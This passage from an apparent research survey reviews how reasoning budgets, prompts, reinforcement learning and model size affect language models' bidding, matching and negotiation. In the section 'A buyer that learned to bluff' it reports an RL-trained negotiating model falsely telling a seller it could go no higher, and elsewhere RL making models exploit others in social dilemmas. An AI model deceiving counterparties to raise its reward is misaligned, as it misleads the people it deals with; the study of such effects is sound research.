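*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test so far of how the reasoning budget alone affects bidding. It gave the same small models different amounts of room to reason before they bid. With enough room, most of them bid almost as well as an exact calculator. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with older models show that prompting a model to think can also make it play worse, depending on what it is told to think about.

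### Choosing from a menu of bids

In each problem, a model learns its private value and sees five or seven possible bids in a first-price auction. Next to each bid is an estimated probability of winning. The prompt also states the formula for expected profit, which is the win probability times the difference between value and bid. Here is an invented menu for a bidder who values the item at $150:

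| Bid | Probability of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 0.20 | $60 | $12.00 |
| $100 | 0.38 | $50 | $19.00 |
| $110 | 0.55 | $40 | $22.00 |
| $120 | 0.70 | $30 | $21.00 |
| $135 | 0.88 | $15 | $13.20 |

The best bid is $110. A bid of $135 wins much more often, but each win earns only $15. The prompt gives the probabilities, so the model does not have to guess how its rivals will bid. When copies of one model bid against each other, a bid that looks wrong might be a good reply to unusual rivals, but here it is a mistake.

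Khaleti and colleagues estimated the real probabilities from about 70 percent of 628 eBay auctions of Palm Pilot organisers, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and used the rest to score the bids. They forced each model to write exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens of reasoning, then took the option with the highest model probability as its answer. Each model faced 216 menus in three random orders, for 648 decisions at each reasoning length. In separate runs, the models could stop reasoning at any point, up to a limit of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens.

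A bid's score is its expected profit as a share of the best available on the menu, so the $135 bid above would score 0.60. Random choice scores 0.711 on average. A calculator that applies the formula scores 0.981, slightly below 1 because the estimated probabilities do not fit the later auctions perfectly. If q(c) is a model's average score with c tokens, the share of the gap to the calculator that reasoning recovers is

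(q(c) − q(0)) ÷ (0.981 − q(0)).

The DeepSeek model scores 0.775 without reasoning and 0.950 with 768 tokens of reasoning. This gain of 0.175 is 85 percent of the possible gain of 0.206.

### Why the gains come late

| Model | Score, 0 tokens | Score, 256 | Score, 512 | Score, 768 | Gap recovered, 768 | Gap recovered, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.950 | 85% | 99% |
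| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.829 | 42% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.916 | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.907 | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.833 | 0.916 | 72% | 100% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 65% | not run |

Without reasoning, the models do little better than chance. The first 256 tokens of reasoning close at most 15 percent of the gap, and the DeepSeek model does slightly worse with 256 tokens than with none. Most of the improvement comes between 256 and 768 tokens.

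The models work through the menu one bid at a time, and a partial list is not enough to identify the best bid. Half of the traces had covered every option after 440 to 656 tokens on five-bid menus and after 544 to 840 on seven-bid menus, depending on the model. The DeepSeek and Qwen models chose correctly 84 to 89 percent of the time when a list that was incomplete at 512 tokens was complete at 768.

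These four models typically stopped on their own after 980 to 1,390 tokens. The extra tokens cost at most about a cent per decision, while the best bid on the median menu had an expected profit of $48, so cutting the reasoning short to save money would not be worth it here.

Asking for more thorough reasoning without raising the token limit can make results worse. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to finish by listing the expected profit of every option, its recovery with a 768-token limit fell from 66 to 44 percent because the longer lists didn't fit.

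The results were similar on AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market. The models recovered 24 to 92 percent of the gap at 768 tokens, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models recovered 99 to 100 percent with the 4,096-token limit.

### Four ways to lose value

A program read the reasoning behind each wrong answer at 768 tokens and assigned the error one of four causes. In the invented menu, the error is "not reached" if the model never calculates $22 for the $110 bid. It is "arithmetic" if the model miscalculates, say, the $120 bid as $24 and so prefers it. It is "cut off" if the model ranks the $110 bid first, runs out of tokens before finishing the list, and names another bid. It is "passed over" if the model finishes the list, with $22 as the largest figure, and still names another bid. The table shows how much of each model's remaining gap came from each cause.

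| Model | Not reached | Arithmetic | Cut off | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Granite-8B | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |

Arithmetic matters much only for Granite. The Qwen models mostly ran out of room.

The experiment's procedure caused much of Phi-4-mini's tendency to pass over the best bid. The researchers had asked for the answer without first inserting the marker that ends the model's reasoning. When Phi-4-mini's reasoning stated a choice, that choice was right 94 percent of the time, but the letter it then gave was right only 55 percent of the time. When the researchers inserted the marker before asking, the model's recovery at 768 tokens rose to 84 percent. With only the original procedure, the model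 would have appeared to reason badly about bids.

Granite's failure is harder to attribute to the procedure. When allowed to stop on its own, it stopped after about 560 tokens and recovered 72 percent of the gap, and passing over the best bid still caused 55 percent of its remaining loss. A larger token budget would not help, because Granite stops well before the limit. It resembles the models in Sobotka and colleagues' study that did not act on what they had internally represented as true.

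An operator can catch many of these errors by comparing the bid with the numbers in the reasoning. Khaleti and colleagues flagged bids that disagreed with the model's own figures and replaced them with the calculator's choice, which raised recovery at 768 tokens to between 84 and 100 percent. Part of the gain comes from using the calculator at all, since replacing any bids with its choices would help. But replacing the 20 percent of bids that looked most suspicious brought average recovery to 89 percent, compared with 74 percent for a random 20 percent.

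### The pull of the highest bid

When the DeepSeek and Qwen models chose wrongly, they picked the highest bid on the menu 40 to 48 percent of the time. If their errors had been random, they would have picked it about 18 percent of the time. In one trace, Qwen3-4B had ranked the best bid first when it ran out of tokens, but it answered with the highest bid. Without the token limit, it finished the list and chose correctly.

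The options were listed in random order, so the researchers could separate the effect of a bid's size from that of its position. When the models answered wrongly, their odds of choosing the highest bid were 3.9 times their odds of choosing another wrong option, with position held fixed. This tendency to choose the highest bid remained when the researchers closed the reasoning before the answer and when they made the models' output more random. It was much weaker in Granite, and the DeepSeek model hardly showed it on AuctionNet.

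At 768 tokens, wrong answers cost bidders 7 to 17 percent of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, more than half of this loss came from choosing the highest bid. GPT-4o's first-price bids and Gemini 3.1 Pro's low prices in the Visa benchmark also won often but earned too little per win. A bias toward winning could explain all three results, but the small DeepSeek and Qwen models may instead choose the option listed with the largest probability when they have not finished the calculation.

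### Three sizes of one model

The three Qwen3 models come from one family, so they test the effect of size better than models from different developers do. They perform similarly. At 768 tokens they recover 72, 66 and 72 percent of the gap, in order of size, and they recover all of it when they have enough tokens to finish.

Larger models may still do better when the token limit is tight. With the reasoning closed before the answer, recovery at 768 tokens was 72 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, 77 percent for the 8-billion one and 86 percent for the 14-billion one. Without a limit, the largest model also used fewer tokens, with a median of 980 against 1,390 for the smallest. But each token took more than three times as much compute, so the smallest model reached the same bids with less compute overall. The menu is too easy to test what a larger model might do in an auction where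 the bidder has to estimate the probabilities herself.

### Telling a model what to think about

Zhu and colleagues used the prompt to change what their four older models reasoned about, but the models still wrote only a short explanation before each decision. The models ranked schools and bid in second-price auctions, and telling the truth is a dominant strategy in both tasks.

| Text added to the prompt | Average ranking error | Average bid error |
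|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | $3.20 |
| Why the truth is safe | 0.2% | $1.95 |
| The possible outcomes, laid out | 1.7% | $1.29 |
| Plan two steps ahead | 5.1% | – |
| Plan one step ahead | 7.8% | – |
| What will the others do? | 5.1% | $3.93 |
| What do the others think you will do? | 9.1% | $3.87 |

The prompt that laid out the outcomes described what happens in the auction if the bidder wins and if she loses. It added that her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. This cut the average bid error by more than half, and a similar description of the matching process cut ranking errors by about the same proportion. All four models improved at both tasks.

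One prompt told the models to consider the possible rival bids and find the best reply to each, which is how one proves that truthful bidding is dominant. The average error barely changed, from $3.24 without the prompt to $3.28 with it. The models had been told to keep their plans to 50 words, which is hardly enough to go through the cases, so they may have had the same problem as Qwen3-8B when its lists no longer fit.

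The evidence for the auction improvements is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. The gains from the outcome and safety prompts are statistically significant on their own, but narrowly miss significance after correcting for all 20 prompts in the study. They also come from only four models. Newer models already bid so close to their value that these prompts had nothing to improve.

### Why planning and guessing about rivals hurt

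The one-step planning prompt asked which school the student would apply to after a rejection, then asked, "Does this affect how you should rank schools?" The correct answer is no. With this prompt, Gemma's error rose from 2.6 to 12.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 1.0 to 4.8 percent, while Claude and Gemini were largely unaffected. Zhu and colleagues suggest that simulating rejections gives a model reasons to second-guess its true preferences when it has not recognised that ranking schools honestly is safe.

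The prompt's wording may also explain the result. This prompt also replaced the usual description of deferred acceptance with a shorter one, which told students that if a school accepts them, "you're matched there". It left out the rule that acceptances are provisional. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final, and a student can benefit from submitting a false ranking. A model could therefore have reasoned sensibly about the wrong mechanism. The smaller increase from two-step planning also fits poorly with the idea that looking further ahead is harmful in itself. Testing the shortened description without the planning question would show how much of the damage the description causes.

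The belief prompts direct attention to rivals' actions and expectations, which are irrelevant when truth-telling is dominant. Asking the models what rivals would do raised the share of auction plans that discussed rivals from 28 to 43 percent, and all four models bid further from their values. Asking what rivals expected raised the share to 51 percent, but its effect on bids was not statistically clear. In the matching task, asking what rivals expected raised Gemma's error from 2.6 to 14.3 percent, although Gemini improved slightly under both belief prompts.

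One prompt about rivals did reduce bid errors, from $3.16 to $2.13. It stated that all bidders were rational and knew the others were too, and asked whether there was a strategy "that all rational bidders would converge on". Given this prompt, the models discussed their rivals less than usual. Its wording suggests that a single best strategy exists, whereas the harmful prompts encourage the model to adjust its bid to a forecast.

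### When rivals do matter

Thinking about rivals can help when the best action depends on what they do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market in which agents repeatedly choose between bidding for work and training to improve their skills. The platform weighs each agent's price against its public reputation, and agents cannot see rivals' bids or anyone's true skill. No strategy is dominant, because a good price depends on what competitors charge.

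All the language-model agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-5. Some received a prompt to assess their own competitiveness, infer rivals' strategies from past results and plan over several rounds. These agents averaged 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 percent for agents told only to reason step by step, and earned about 50 percent more. Each of the three instructions raised market share, whether tested alone or with the others. Prompts of similar length with irrelevant instructions did no better than the step-by-step prompt, so extra structure alone did not help.

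These gains came partly at the expense of the other agents, because market shares add up to 100 percent. The results show that the prompt gives an agent an advantage over rivals without it, but not that it would help if every agent used it. Still, planning and modelling rivals helped here but hurt in Zhu and colleagues' matching task, which fits the difference between the two settings.

### More effort in a negotiation

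*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning settings of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Five coding agents shared one machine to run their programs. They bid credits for time on it, could message one another privately, and then voted on the order. Language models classified the arguments in each round.

| Argument or behaviour | High reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest job goes first | 14.0% | 16.8% |
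| Drop an issue from the negotiation | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Nearest deadline goes first | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Reopen an agreement | 0% | 3.0% |
| Claim priority because of time already spent | 0% | 3.0% |
| Reputation, reciprocity or coalitions | 0% | 0% |

With more reasoning, Luna used a wider range of arguments. One of the added arguments is wrong, because an agent whose deadline has already passed gains nothing from going first. More reasoning did not lead Luna to trade favours or form coalitions, although some other models did so often. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, offered or honoured reciprocal deals in 19 percent of rounds.

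Both settings allow a lot of reasoning, so the comparison does not show how Luna would play if it answered at once. The study's main comparison of models also gives slightly different figures for Luna, including 5 percent for dropping an issue, so differences of a few points may be noise. Because the negotiation has no known best strategy, we cannot tell from Luna's wider range of arguments whether it played better.

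### Calculations that reasoning can finish

Extra reasoning helped most in the bidding menu, where the model had all the information it needed and a short calculation gave the answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of task, in which the open model gpt-oss-20b gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion from it. Raising the model's reasoning effort reduced its losses by 10.9 percentage points when it drew conclusions, but by only 3.0 points when it chose what evidence to gather. The model wrote far more while gathering evidence, so the number of tokens cannot explain the difference.

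Models can also reason for too long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that models often reach a correct solution well before they stop, and *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) gives examples of a model finding the right answer and then reasoning its way to a wrong one. The menu experiment found little sign of this problem. Granite, the one model that usually stopped well short of 768 tokens, recovered 72 percent of the gap when it stopped by itself and 70 percent when the researchers made it continue to 768 tokens and closed its reasoning before asking for the answer. However, the researchers did not make any model continue for thousands of tokens after it had finished.

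In a strategy-proof mechanism, a model that already knows that reporting truthfully is safe has little to gain from more reasoning, and predicting rivals' behavior or imagining rejections gives it reasons to deviate. Longer reasoning also cannot correct a misread rule, as Claude Sonnet 5's "price to win" bids showed. More reasoning is more likely to help in first-price and common-value auctions, where finding the right bid takes calculation. The common-value auction would be the harder test, because the model would have to work out for itself how winning changes its estimate of the item's value. The menu removes this step by printing the probabilities.

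## Separating the effects of training and model size

Auction results alone cannot explain why GPT-5-mini bids so much more accurately than GPT-4o. Experiments that compare one model before and after training, or several sizes of one model family, give better evidence about the cause. They help test three claims that are easy to confuse: that training teaches a model to calculate equilibria, that training makes a model pursue its own payoff, and that size alone has either effect. Most of these experiments use small games with stated payoffs or price negotiations, and very few use auctions.

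### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common form of reasoning training. A program scores the model's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program might compare an answer with a known solution or calculate a buyer's savings from the final price. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) breaks the method into a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. The reward function matters most here, because a model rewarded for correct answers may learn something quite different from one rewarded for profit.

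A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares the answers with each other. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Suppose a model answers an economics question four times. It earns 5 points for a correct answer and loses 3 for a wrong one, and only its first answer is correct. The average reward is −1 and the standard deviation is 3.46.

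| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 6 | 1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | −3 | −2 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | −3 | −2 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | −3 | −2 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If three of the four answers were correct, each of those would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A cap limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

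Researchers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. This can teach it methods it would never have come up with by itself.

### Learning to find an equilibrium

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods to train Recon, a model with 7 billion parameters. Recon started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons before it answers, so the experiment measures what training in economics adds to a reasoning model. A larger model first attempted 1,800 economics problems. The researchers kept the 868 reasoning traces that led to correct answers and trained the small model to imitate them. They then applied GRPO to all 1,800 problems, using the rewards in the example above plus a smaller reward for partly correct answers and penalties for bad formatting.

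On 300 new questions, accuracy rose from 48.3 percent to 59.7 percent after imitation and to 63.0 percent after GRPO, a total gain of 14.7 points. But the same results table lists 186 correct answers for the final model, which would be 62.0 percent and a gain of 13.7 points. Imitation accounts for most of the gain either way. By that count, GRPO added only seven correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

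The researchers also had two copies of each model play ten games that were not in the training data. They recorded how often the result was a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only its own action. The table gives this as a percentage of 20 trials per game.

| Game | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
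| Stag hunt | 50 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Battle of the sexes | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Wait-go | 15 | 25 | 70 | 65 |
| Duopolistic competition | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Escalation | 15 | 95 | 85 | 100 |
| Monopoly | 95 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Hot-cold | 5 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| Draco | 40 | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Trigame | 5 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 35 | 59 | 63 | 69 |

Recon reached equilibrium in 137 of 200 trials, 19 more than the starting model. Two games, wait-go and hot-cold, account for 14 of those 19. Recon did no better than the starting model in monopoly, slightly worse in duopolistic competition and clearly worse in trigame. Duopolistic competition, where two firms compete for a market, is probably the closest of the ten games to an auction. No version of the model reached equilibrium in it more than 15 percent of the time.

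Some failures may come from poor coordination rather than poor calculation. Battle of the sexes and stag hunt each have two equilibria in which the players choose matching actions, so two copies that can find both may still fail to settle on the same one. The training problems included 250 on backward induction, solving a game from its last move to its first. The last five games in the table are sequential, so the model had practised the method they require even though the games were new.

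Because the starting weights and size are the same, the gain must come from the extra training. But the researchers did not train a comparison model on unrelated problems, so some of the gain might come from general practice rather than from training on economics problems. They also describe the reasoning as longer after GRPO than after imitation, so the model may be computing more per move as well as computing better.

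The table also gives a hint of what the original reasoning training did. The starting model reached equilibrium far more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, but almost all of the difference came from the sequential games, where the starting model averaged 79 percent and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 32 percent. In the five simultaneous games, which are more like a sealed-bid auction, the averages were 39 and 37 percent, respectively. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because DeepSeek built the starting model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5.

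### Games without names

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used randomly generated payoff tables so that the model could not recall answers from textbooks. In each game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The model had to give a mixed strategy for each player, meaning a probability for every action.

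They scored answers by exploitability, which is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to her best reply. If A is the table of payoffs to the row player, p her probabilities and q the column player's, then

exploitability = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pA)_j.

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q. The second is the lowest payoff the column player could limit her to when she plays p. The two terms are equal in equilibrium, so exploitability is zero.

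In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose a model has the row player show heads 70 percent of the time and the column player 50 percent. Against that column strategy, the row player can earn at most 0. Against that row strategy, the column player can always show tails, which gives the row player 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. The exploitability is the difference between these two payoffs, 0.4. Nie and colleagues divide it by twice the range of payoffs, which is 4 in this game, to get 0.10. They count an answer as a success only if the result is below 0.10, so this one narrowly fails.

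The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on games with two or three actions per player. One version imitated solutions from an exact solver. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward of one minus the scaled exploitability and no example solutions. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for the trained versions.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
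| Untrained, best of four answers | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitation, best of four answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| GRPO, best of four answers | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Imitation, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| GRPO, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |

Both kinds of training helped with games larger than any in the training data. Imitation worked better and more reliably than GRPO. The three GRPO runs differed only in their random seeds, but their success rates on 5×5 games were 58, 40 and 14 percent.

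The best-of-four figures overstate what a user would get, because the researchers used the exact exploitability to choose the best answer, which a user could not do without solving the game. On first answers, at every game size above 2×2, the GRPO version did worse than a simple rule that always plays the action with the best worst-case outcome.

A further test gives stronger evidence that training taught the model something about strategy. The researchers hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The imitation-trained model solved 95 percent of these, but only 1 percent of ordinary 12×12 games. When the added payoffs were random, so that the extra actions mattered, it solved 6 percent. The model could evidently ignore bad actions in a large table, and prompt length did not cause its failures on the other 12×12 games.

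The untrained model's low scores do not measure what a model could do with time to think, because the prompt required the strategies in a strict format with nothing else. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B produced a valid answer only 8 percent of the time. The small models that chose bids from a menu also did little better than chance when they had no room to reason.

These experiments support the claim that training can teach approximate equilibrium calculation, at least in small games. Neither rewarded the model for winning. Recon earned points for correct answers, and Nie and colleagues scored both players' strategies together. Nie and colleagues also show that one simple way of rewarding wins would teach nothing under GRPO, because if the same answer earns r as the row player and −r as the column player, its two advantages cancel exactly.

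### A buyer that learned to bluff

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did reward a model for its own gains. They trained Qwen3-30B to haggle over products from Amazon with a seller that ran on an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

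R = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|.

In one example, a bottle of cologne costs the seller $23.24, and the buyer has a budget of $56. A price of $30 gives the buyer a reward of 26 ÷ 32.76, or 0.79. A price of $56 gives zero, as does failing to agree, and offering more than the budget carries a one-point penalty. When the budget is below the cost, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away.

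The buyer's strategy went through four phases over 60 updates, each based on 512 negotiations. It first learned to open with much lower offers. By about the twelfth update, these were so low that many sellers refused to deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and more sellers agreed. From about the thirtieth update, its opening offers fell again, but it kept the seller talking longer and still reached a deal about 90 percent of the time.

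The untrained buyer opened at $50 for the cologne and offered its full budget of $56 when the seller asked for $60. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher," although it had another $26 to spend. The reward depended only on the price and the rules of the negotiation, so it did not discourage the buyer from making false statements.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer and many untrained models on 128 new products:

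| Buyer | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | −0.11 | 52% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.11 | 79% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.35 | 84% | 0.8% |

Training affected reward far more than model size did. It raised the reward of the 30-billion-parameter model by 0.75, while the rewards of the untrained Qwen3 models differed by only 0.22 between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The study also ran five models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the reward of four models by 0.05 to 0.21 and slightly lowered that of gpt-oss-120b.

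The trained buyer had practised against the seller used in this test. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not trained with, its reward fell to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. Its tougher bargaining won better prices but also led to more failed negotiations. It reached a deal 75 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4.

The trained and untrained buyers both received a prompt to spend as little money as possible. Training therefore made the model much better at pursuing a goal it had already been given. The experiment does not test whether the model would bargain as hard for itself without that instruction.

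*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a similar change in smaller models and separates the effects of the two training stages. In a bargaining task based on Craigslist listings, imitation training introduced low opening offers and made buyers reveal their target price less often. Reinforcement learning then made them concede more slowly and commit more firmly, with phrases such as "final offer". In the four settings analysed, trained models wrote fewer total tokens per turn, so longer reasoning cannot explain their tougher bargaining.

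*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence of a shift towards self-interest. It trained models in social dilemmas, where each player does better by acting selfishly, but if both do so, they do worse than if both had cooperated. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. Training them instead with an algorithm that accounts for how the opponent learns led to higher joint payoffs and still protected them against greedy opponents.

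There is therefore good evidence that training makes a model pursue its own payoff when the reward is that payoff, though the algorithm also matters. Training on mathematics problems may not have the same effect, because a correct proof earns the same reward whether or not the model is selfish.

### One model family at several sizes

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The study also varied the temperature, the wording, the numerical precision of the model's weights, and whether the model had received instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It covered all 360 combinations.

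One of the games was a beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick without strategy, so their numbers average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33.3, a level-2 player expects level-1 play and picks 22.2, and so on towards the equilibrium at 0. Human players pick about 37 on average.

Guesses generally fell as the models got larger, which suggests deeper reasoning, but two of the six sizes broke the pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 at the lowest precision but 44.5 and 39.2 at higher ones, so its near-equilibrium guess was an artefact of compression. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This is 100 multiplied by two thirds twice, so the model may have started reasoning from the highest possible number instead of the midpoint.

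Teo reports a perfect ordering by size at three of the five temperatures when these two models are excluded (p = 0.042). Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so this p-value is the 1-in-24 chance of getting the predicted order by luck. This is weak evidence, especially since the excluded models include the largest.

The other game was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each player. The contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. Larger models adjusted their contributions more closely to what others gave. For each extra token that the others contributed on average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more and the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. The larger model's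 responses were therefore closer to people's, but not closer to those of a rational egoist, who would contribute nothing whatever the others gave.

Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing at four of five temperatures. Instruction training raised opening contributions and affected them much more than size did. Training can therefore also make models less selfish, although Teo cites other studies in which reasoning models free-ride more.

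In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the effect of size on cooperation depended on the model family. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything in the final round of a public goods game, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed half, and the 32-billion-parameter model contributed nothing. Among Qwen2.5 models, the contribution rose from 48 percent at 7 billion parameters to 79 percent at 14 billion. Greater size alone does not seem to make models reliably favour their own payoff.

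### Does scaling alone suffice?

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models and concluded that size is not the only influence on strategic reasoning. Each model played 13 games 30 times. The researchers then estimated τ, the average number of steps of reasoning about the other player that best fits its choices. In their statistical model, a player who reasons k steps chooses an action with expected payoff U with a probability proportional to

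exp(γ × k × U),

where γ measures how consistently she picks the action that looks best.

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-405B gives far too little evidence to settle whether size affects τ. The smaller model has a higher τ in 8 of the 13 games, but the appendix lists γ as 0.000 for at least one of the two models in 10 of the 13. If γ is zero, the formula gives every action the same probability at every level of reasoning, so τ cannot be estimated from the player's choices. Llama-3.1-8B has the higher τ in two of the other three games.

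Other results in the same appendix suggest that size has an effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of four sizes to imitate the reasoning of its large R1 model. Their average τ over the 13 games rises from 0.87 at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.03 at 7 billion, 1.40 at 14 billion and 1.65 at 32 billion. The ranking of the four models varies a great deal between games, and the appendix doesn't include γ for them, so some estimates may be as uninformative as those for Llama.

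The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training in a large model, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 has a higher τ in 10 of the 13 games. In the basic cooperation game, its τ is 3.55 and V3's is 0.18. But R1 also writes out long reasoning before it chooses. When Jia and colleagues told V3 to reason step by step, V3's τ rose to 3.27 in the cooperation game and came within 0.1 of R1's in the three social dilemmas. Much of R1's advantage in these games may therefore come from reasoning before it chooses.

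The prompt did not help V3 in two games where the players were unsure which of two payoff tables applied. V3 scored about 1 with the prompt, compared with 4.2 for R1. Reasoning training may matter more when information is missing. These figures need some caution because the appendix appears to have swapped the γ values of V3 and R1.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) varied training and size separately by applying the same training recipe to Qwen3 models of three sizes. Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning raised the win rate on the training games by 32 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 21 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. On games outside the training data, the gains were only 4 and 7 points. In a larger set of competitive games, the smallest model gained 80 points on the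 Elo scale used in chess and the largest gained 39, which would raise their expected scores against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to about 61 and 56 percent. Size still mattered after training, as the small models were level with GPT-4o while the largest ranked second, behind GPT-5-mini.

Size may therefore help with strategic calculation, but the evidence is uneven, and the effect can disappear on easy tasks. The three Qwen3 models that chose bids from a menu performed equally well once they had enough tokens to finish.

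### From payoff tables to auctions

A matrix game lists every payoff, but a bidder in an auction has to work out the payoffs from the rules and her rivals' possible values. Even a small auction makes a large table. With two possible values and three possible bids, a bidder has nine plans that name a bid for each value, so two bidders make a 9×9 table. In one training run, Nie and colleagues' imitation-trained model solved 16 percent of 8×8 games and 2 percent of 12×12 games. Many plans in an auction are obviously bad, such as bidding more than the item is worth in a first-price auction, and the trained model was good at ignoring bad actions. But Nie and colleagues tested only games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, and auctions are not games of that kind.

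In a first-price auction, a model can derive the two-thirds rule instead of using a payoff table. Training on mathematics might therefore help it more there than with a table of arbitrary payoffs, though no experiment has confirmed this.

Haggling resembles a first-price auction because a lower price means a larger profit but a smaller chance of a deal. But the trained buyer could open at $10 and raise its offer after a refusal, while a bidder in a sealed-bid auction bids only once. Bidding that low would lose many auctions the bidder should have won, so a model would have to learn a different balance between price and the chance of winning.

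The only direct auction result in these experiments comes from Recon. In a first-price auction against GPT-4o-mini, the starting model won 4 of 10 games, and Recon won 5 of 10 both after imitation and after GRPO. One extra win in ten games could easily be luck, and a win rate does not measure how close the bids were to equilibrium. The training data also included 150 problems about attitudes to risk in bidding, so auctions were not entirely new to the model.

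## Exploitation of gaps in the rules

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to haggle told a seller that it could go no higher when it still had money to spend. Submitting a false ranking under the Boston mechanism is also untruthful, but few people would call it cheating. Both cases could support a claim that capable models exploit rules, but they are evidence of different things.

### Best replies, overlooked features and deception

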